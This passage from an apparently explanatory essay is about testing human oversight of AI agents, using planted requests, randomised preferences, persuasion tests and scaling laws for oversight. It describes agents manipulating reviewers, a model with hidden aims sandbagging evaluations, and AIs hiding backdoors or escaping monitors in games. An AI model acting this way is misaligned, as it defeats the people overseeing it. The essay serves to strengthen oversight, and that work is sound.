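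Agents' requests can easily grow beyond what reviewers can attend to, so Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add staff. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions entirely for people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

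### How many manipulative requests get through

At 10 a week, the company would receive about 1,000 requests of the most dangerous kind in two years. Suppose 20 of them are manipulative and should be refused. Rewriting neutralises 10. Each reviewer would accept 20% of the other 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so both accept 12%, or 1.2 requests. The hold reverses a third of those, which leaves about 0.8 harmful approvals. (All of these rates are invented for illustration.)

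This calculation assumes that the 10 requests that survive rewriting are no more persuasive than the original 20. But rewriting mostly removes flattery and false urgency, so the survivors are likely to be the ones that rely on selected facts, and these may be the most persuasive. If each reviewer would accept 40% of them, the pair accepts 28%:

| Assumption about the 10 survivors | Both reviewers accept | Harmful approvals after the hold |
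|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer accepts 20%, with independent errors | 4% | 0.3 |
| Each accepts 20%, with correlated errors | 12% | 0.8 |
| Each accepts 40%, with correlated errors | 28% | 1.9 |

The estimate in the last row is seven times the one in the first, although the company has the same safeguards in both.

An acceptance rate can double in this way without anything unusual happening. Suppose the company tested its reviewers on all 20 original requests, and they accepted 20% on average. They could have accepted none of the 10 that relied on tone and 40% of the 10 that relied on facts. The rewriter would then neutralise only requests that nobody would have accepted, so it would stop half of all manipulative outputs without preventing any harmful approvals.

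The share that gets through is always

P(survives rewriting) × P(persuades both reviewers, given that it survived rewriting) × P(survives the hold, given that it did both).

The company can therefore multiply the rates if it measures each one on the requests that reach that stage. Multiplying rates that were measured separately, each on a fresh set of typical requests, is a mistake. The hold has the same problem. If the engineer usually catches lies about files and the reviewers have already caught most of those, she may reverse a tenth of the remaining requests instead of a third, which would leave 2.5 harmful approvals.

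The correlation might also shrink once the weaker requests were gone. But even if the reviewers' errors on the 10 remaining requests were independent, a 40% acceptance rate would leave 1.1 harmful approvals.

### What the second reviewer costs

The other 980 requests in this example are good. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, and these errors have the same correlation of 0.5, one reviewer would block 49 and the pair would block about 72. On the more optimistic assumption about persuasion, the second reviewer reduces harmful approvals from 1.3 to 0.8. Adding the second reviewer therefore blocks about 44 more good requests for each additional harmful one it stops.

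This is a good trade for administrator access to every server, where one mistake could do far more harm than 44 delays, but a bad one for renaming draft files. A company that counted only the harmful requests it stopped would keep adding reviewers in both cases.

### Planted requests with known answers

Reviewers often can't tell when an AI has influenced them, so the company has to test what they do. The simplest method is to add requests it knows are bad. US airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons that aren't in the bags onto screeners' X-ray displays, and US clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results are withheld from them.

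*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tests for the people who oversee AI agents at AI companies. The tests would measure how many planted flaws get past both the software monitors and the human reviewers, and how many flawed proposals people overrule. Outside groups have tested some of the monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. The nearest equivalent may be Anthropic's test with dangerous commands planted among its coding agent's prompts.

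In the example company, a planted request might pair a persuasive explanation with a payroll change that removes the check for duplicate payments. If the reviewers approve it, the system quietly cancels it. The company should also plant the same change without an explanation. If reviewers accept the two versions equally often, they are missing the fault, and protecting them from persuasion won't help much.

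The company should insert planted requests at the start of the pipeline, so that each safeguard is tested on what the earlier ones let through. But at the optimistic rates above, only 50 of 100 planted requests would remain after rewriting and 6 after the two reviewers, which is too few to test the hold. The company could then plant more requests like those 6.

Rare failures take many tests to find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 4% of bad requests get through, as in the optimistic calculation, the company would need 113 planted requests for the same chance. If it planted 74 and none got through, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of failure is below 4%. Planting those 74 would take nearly a year and a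 half at a rate of one for every ten real requests of the most dangerous kind. A small company may have to accept a rough estimate or share its tests with others.

Reviewers may also recognise a planted request and look at it more carefully, so Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in practice. Requests from the company's own history are more realistic, but their correct verdicts aren't known in advance. Reid and colleagues suggest having people establish the correct verdict with plenty of time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers decide under a normal workload.

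A refusal counts as a success only if the reviewer found the fault. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a study in which machine-learning researchers looked for planted errors in an AI-written paper. Software could score an automated auditor against a list of the corrupted claims, but matching people's written findings to the errors required a separate scoring guide. If reviewers' findings weren't matched to the errors, a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. Including some good requests in the test would also identify such a reviewer, and would show how many good requests the pipeline blocks.

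The same tests can measure how much evidence the rewriter removes. Before planting a request, the company lists the facts a reviewer needs to judge it, such as the agent's doubt about whether it removed the bank details. It then counts how many of these facts remain after rewriting. It can also randomly give some reviewers the original explanation and others the rewritten one. If reviewers who see the original catch more faults, the loss of evidence is hurting review more than the removal of persuasion is helping it.

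Catching a fault helps only if someone acts in time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. Tests should therefore measure how long it takes someone to stop the agent, and check what happens when many alarms arrive together. People at Anthropic review about 50 flagged records of agent activity a week, and at that rate 5,000 flags would take nearly two years.

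### Randomly assigned preferences

Planted faults can't measure deferral on questions where either answer is acceptable. For these, the company can use the method of Herdağdelen and colleagues and let a coin flip decide what the agent recommends. It might ask reviewers to choose between two equally good ways of organising a test database. The measure of deferral is

(share choosing option A when the agent recommends A) − (share choosing A when it recommends B).

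If 35 of 50 reviewers choose A when the agent recommends it, and 20 of 50 choose A when it recommends B, the difference is 30 percentage points. With such small groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 49 points, so the company shouldn't use the result to compare individual reviewers.

A high score means that the reviewers' agreement isn't independent evidence. It doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake, since a team could catch nearly every planted fault and still have a high score. The coin flips are safe only if the company would be happy with either result, so they shouldn't be used for real decisions about access or money.

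### Persuasion by a trusted model

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has proposed testing persuasion more directly. A model that the testers already have reason to trust would try to persuade people about questions whose answers the testers know. A trusted model is useful because one with a hidden aim might deliberately argue badly during the test to make people feel safer than they were.

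Suppose the model argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. If it moves 60% of mistaken reviewers to the right answer but only 10% of correct reviewers to the wrong one, the reviewers are mostly responding to good reasons. If the figures are 60% and 55%, the reviewers are responding to skilful argument almost regardless of the truth. The difference between these two rates is more informative than how often reviewers change their minds, since a reviewer who never changed her mind would ignore good evidence as well as bad.

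A company could adapt the set-up in *LLM Wardens* (2026) to test its pipeline. In that set-up, a model with a hidden goal, such as getting access to someone's files, talks to a person while a second model watches and can privately warn that person. The company could run its own version with and without the warnings, or with and without a rewriter, to see which measures protect its reviewers.

The alignment writer Wei Dai objected that some questions have no known answer to test people against, which is a serious limitation. Testers can establish whether a file contains raw invoice rows, but they may have no agreed answer on whether a long-term research plan is wise or a moral argument is sound. Reviewers who do well on the files might do badly on the arguments, because they can't check whether a moral argument is sound by looking at rows of data.

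Random preferences help a little, because they measure influence without requiring a right answer. The company could also check whether reviewers reach the same conclusion whichever side they hear first. Neither method shows that the conclusion is correct, because reviewers could be consistently wrong. Davidson's test would work well for most of this company's requests, because the records show the right answer. It would give little assurance about the few requests that depend mainly on judgment, which is a good reason not to let agents decide those.

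A good result also applies only to the model that did the persuading. If the trusted model is older and weaker than the agents it stands in for, the test will underestimate the danger.

### When the agent is more capable than its overseer

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied how oversight changes as this gap grows by having AI models play both roles in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

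Each model received separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight, on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the number of points by which the opponent's rating exceeds the overseer's. Equal players each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, one 400 points behind wins 9%, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

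However, skill at a game doesn't always rise in step with general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from a public ranking of chatbots. They fitted lines to the relationship and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight | Who played better as general ability rose |
|---|---|---|
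| Debate | 51.7% | The judge, but not the debaters |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides, the villagers more |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides, the attacker more |
| Wargames | 9.4% | The monitor, but hardly the escaping AI |

Success generally fell further as the gap widened. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, so debate isn't a real exception.

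These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that worked best. Every step has to succeed, so five independent steps that each work 90% of the time would all succeed only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps might depend on one another, as the company's safeguards do, in ways that make errors larger or smaller.

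The percentages aren't forecasts for human reviewers, because all the overseers were AI models, the games were simple, and the researchers had instructed the opposing models to deceive. People would often have found the backdoors obvious. More capable attackers also won more often at Backdoor Code because more of their programs worked, not because they hid the malicious part better. A human reviewer with a reliable log and a two-day hold has advantages these overseers lacked.

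The company can still use the method before it adopts a stronger agent. It could have the old and new models write explanations for the same planted requests and compare how many faults its reviewers catch with each. If the catch rate were 90% with the old model and 75% with the new one, the company could extend the hold to more kinds of request before giving the new agent any access.
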